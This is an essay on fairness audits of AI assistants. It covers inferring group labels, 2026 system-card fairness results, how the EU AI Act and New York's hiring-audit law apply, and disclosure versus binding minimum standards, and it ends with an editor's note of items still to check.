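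A company's own auditors have more access to its data than outsiders do, but less independence. Raman and colleagues note that OpenAI's study of names was possible only with sensitive internal data, but that a company's priorities and incentives limit what its own auditors pursue. Outsiders don't share the company's assumptions about who its users are. Harvey and colleagues add that independent auditors are better able to publish what they find. Raman and colleagues therefore support giving outsiders more access to systems and legal protection for their tests.

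User complaints can't replace such audits. Someone who gets a thin answer about a visa can't see the fuller answer another user received, so they have nothing obvious to report. Incident reports are better for finding a single shocking answer than a small difference across thousands of ordinary ones.

### Group labels that users have not given

A counterfactual audit needs no personal data because the auditor makes up the users. An observational audit has to sort real users into groups, but most of them have never told the assistant their race, education or first language.

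Raman and colleagues want companies that deploy assistants to collect and disclose information about users' social groups, so that auditors can find where a model underperforms. They warn that sharing an identity can be unsafe for some people, such as noncitizens and queer users, and that collecting or inferring it may expose them to surveillance. To reduce the danger, they suggest that companies collect as few traits as possible, separate data collection from storage and analysis, and show the results only to auditors and public agencies.

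Companies can avoid asking by inferring each user's group, but mistakes in the labels hide part of any gap. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of men's questions correctly and 80% of women's, with 100 users of each gender who all ask equally many questions. A model guesses gender as well as Llama 3.3 did from chat histories, recognising 89% of the men and half of the women. The audit would then find these accuracies:

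labelled as men: (89 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.80) / 139 ≈ 86.4%

labelled as women: (11 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.80) / 61 ≈ 81.8%

The true gap is 10 points, but the audit finds 4.6. If the auditor knows how often the labels are right, it's possible to correct for this:

true gap = measured gap / (share of "men" who are men + share of "women" who are women − 1)

Here that gives 4.6 / (0.64 + 0.82 − 1) = 10. The correction works only if women the model misclassified as men get answers of the same quality as other women. That may well be false, because the model often attributed technical questions to men, and those questions may be harder. Inference also creates a sensitive record about people who chose not to provide one.

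Volunteers can supply accurate labels, and even a small sample can show how often inferred labels are wrong. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't. People who ask about immigration status, for example, have good reason to refuse. If they do, an audit of volunteers would miss the requests where a bad answer could do the most damage.

A developer can also have a language model read private chats and return only totals, so that no employee sees them. Eloundou and colleagues did something similar, using GPT-4o to grade answers to real requests. Outsiders can't inspect the cases behind a figure, so they have to trust the grader, and GPT-4o was a poor substitute for human raters on stereotypes about Hispanic users. Totals can also identify people when a group is very small, so a careful company may have to withhold figures for the groups about which least is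 known.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's published fairness results for 2026 mainly compare users with women's names to users with men's names. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 covers language groups instead, with exam scores averaged over many languages.

| Model | Groups | What the developer measured | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | Women's and men's names | Harmful stereotypes | A score for each of three models |
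| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Speakers of many languages | Accuracy on exam questions | An average for each test |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Women's and men's names | Harmful stereotypes | A chart |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Users under 18 | Safety in six sensitive areas | A score for each area |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a stereotyping score of 0.0101 for that model, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant (lower is better). The GPT-5.5 score is 40% higher than the GPT-5.3 score, but OpenAI says the difference is not statistically meaningful because the confidence intervals overlap.

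Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that nothing changed, because two intervals can overlap even when the scores differ significantly. OpenAI used a more sensitive paired test elsewhere in the same card to check whether GPT-5.5 Instant had become worse at avoiding prohibited content. It doesn't print the intervals for the fairness scores, so readers can't tell how large an increase the overlap check could have missed. The rise could still be due to chance, but OpenAI reports no equivalence test that would rule out a meaningful increase.

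The test used for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 doesn't cover dialect, education or experience with AI, and it also leaves out race and answer quality. It doesn't show what happens when a name is stored in ChatGPT's memory. Harvey and colleagues distinguish audits of a model from audits of an application built on it. OpenAI's test is closer to an audit of the model, and a model could pass it even if search or memory worked badly for some users.

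OpenAI's accuracy tests may miss some of the same people. To measure factual errors, OpenAI used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a mistake. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so people who know little about a subject or struggle to read the answer will flag fewer, though they may be the most likely to act on them. OpenAI presents these conversations as difficult cases and doesn't claim that they represent all users.

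OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra kept to its stricter rules for teenagers, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas. These age results don't show whether teenagers get equally good answers to ordinary questions, which a fairness audit would test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists seven main points about the launch, including hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and protection for under-18s. None concerns whether different groups of users get equally good answers. The omission suggests that OpenAI wants readers to know about these other risks before fairness, though it doesn't prove that nobody tested for fairness.

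Developers could fill the gaps in these cards with little work. OpenAI could add a score for each racial group and dialect to a test it already runs, and Anthropic could report the lowest-scoring language beside each average. Better measurements of answer quality would take more work, because someone has to check that the grader is equally reliable for every group.

### Where the law applies

Laws against biased AI developed mostly around decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They fit an assistant less well when the person affected is the user.

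The European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop systems it classes as high-risk. Raman and colleagues (2025) describe how the wording softened from an early draft, which required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. The final text requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. Whether data meet even this softer standard depends on whom the system will serve, which the developer of a general-purpose model may not know.

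The data standard applies to high-risk systems, and answering questions does not by itself put an assistant in that category. The Act has separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. Under a code of practice for these models, companies should document them and assess possible harms, including illegal discrimination. But Raman and colleagues read the code as giving priority to serious incidents over the accumulated effects of biased answers. For example, incomplete advice to Spanish speakers might affect far more people than a single dramatic failure, yet never count as an incident.

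Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies someone else's model may also become a provider. For instance, a company that retrains an open model to answer tenants' questions could take on both sets of obligations.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its main measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The ratio doesn't apply to an assistant that helps people write their applications, because the assistant doesn't select candidates.

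An exemption can also weaken the New York law. According to Raman and colleagues, the law exempts tools that operate with human oversight, but studies find that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. The researchers conclude that regulators should examine the whole system, including the people who use its output.

### Disclosure or binding limits

In October 2025, Raman and colleagues proposed requiring disclosure and evaluation instead of fixed fairness outcomes, partly because limits on biased output could prevent useful work. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to help find old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

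Disclosing which companies use a model would make it harder for the supplier and the deployer to blame each other when a product discriminates. It would also reveal when the same people are harmed repeatedly. If a bank, a school and a housing office all build their assistants on one model that misreads a dialect, people who speak that dialect will face the same failure at all three, but separate audits of the products would make it look like three small problems.

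One proposal for products that personalise answers is to disclose information at two levels. The company would tell the public what kinds of personal information the assistant uses, and let each user see the details held about them. These disclosures would also help outside auditors decide whether to signal a user's group through memory, past chats or the request itself.

The proposal doesn't require developers to disclose their training data. Raman and colleagues reason that companies consider the data proprietary and that researchers don't yet know how to interpret it. This exemption is broader than necessary. A company could publish the amount of text per language, or the share that its filters remove from each dialect, without releasing any of the text. These figures would show where to test the assistant, though they wouldn't predict how fair it is.

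Raman and colleagues accept that market pressure alone won't produce enough disclosure and that regulation is necessary. The case for also setting binding limits on the results is that a company could meet every disclosure duty without narrowing the gap between user groups. For example, a county could report each year that its election assistant gives fewer complete answers in Spanish than in English without changing the assistant.

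Their objection that a general-purpose model has no fixed context is much weaker once someone has chosen a use for it. The county knows which languages its voters speak, and its officials can write the correct answers. A rule could set the kind of minimum that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, such as complete answers to at least 85% of a set of voting questions in each language.

Under such a rule, a company could tune its product to the questions if they were public, so the testers would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly. The cost could also push small organisations out, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want duties to grow with a company's resources and with the possible harm. They would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, who those people are and whether they can avoid the system. A threshold based only on computing power would not cover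 a small assistant that a whole county has to use.

Minimum standards are easiest to defend for narrow public services where people agree on the correct answers. A general assistant writes stories, explains tax forms and comforts people, and nobody has a list of correct answers on which to base a minimum standard for all of that. For such an assistant, it is more workable to require developers to test it and publish the results.

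<!-- Editor's note, not for print: no official legal page was available for this section. Still to be checked and added: the EU AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to detect bias and any change of dates, Colorado's AI law, and whether the external audits under the White House accord cover fairness. The description of New York's impact ratio also needs checking against the city's rules. No 2026 system card from Google, Meta or other developers was available for the survey. -->
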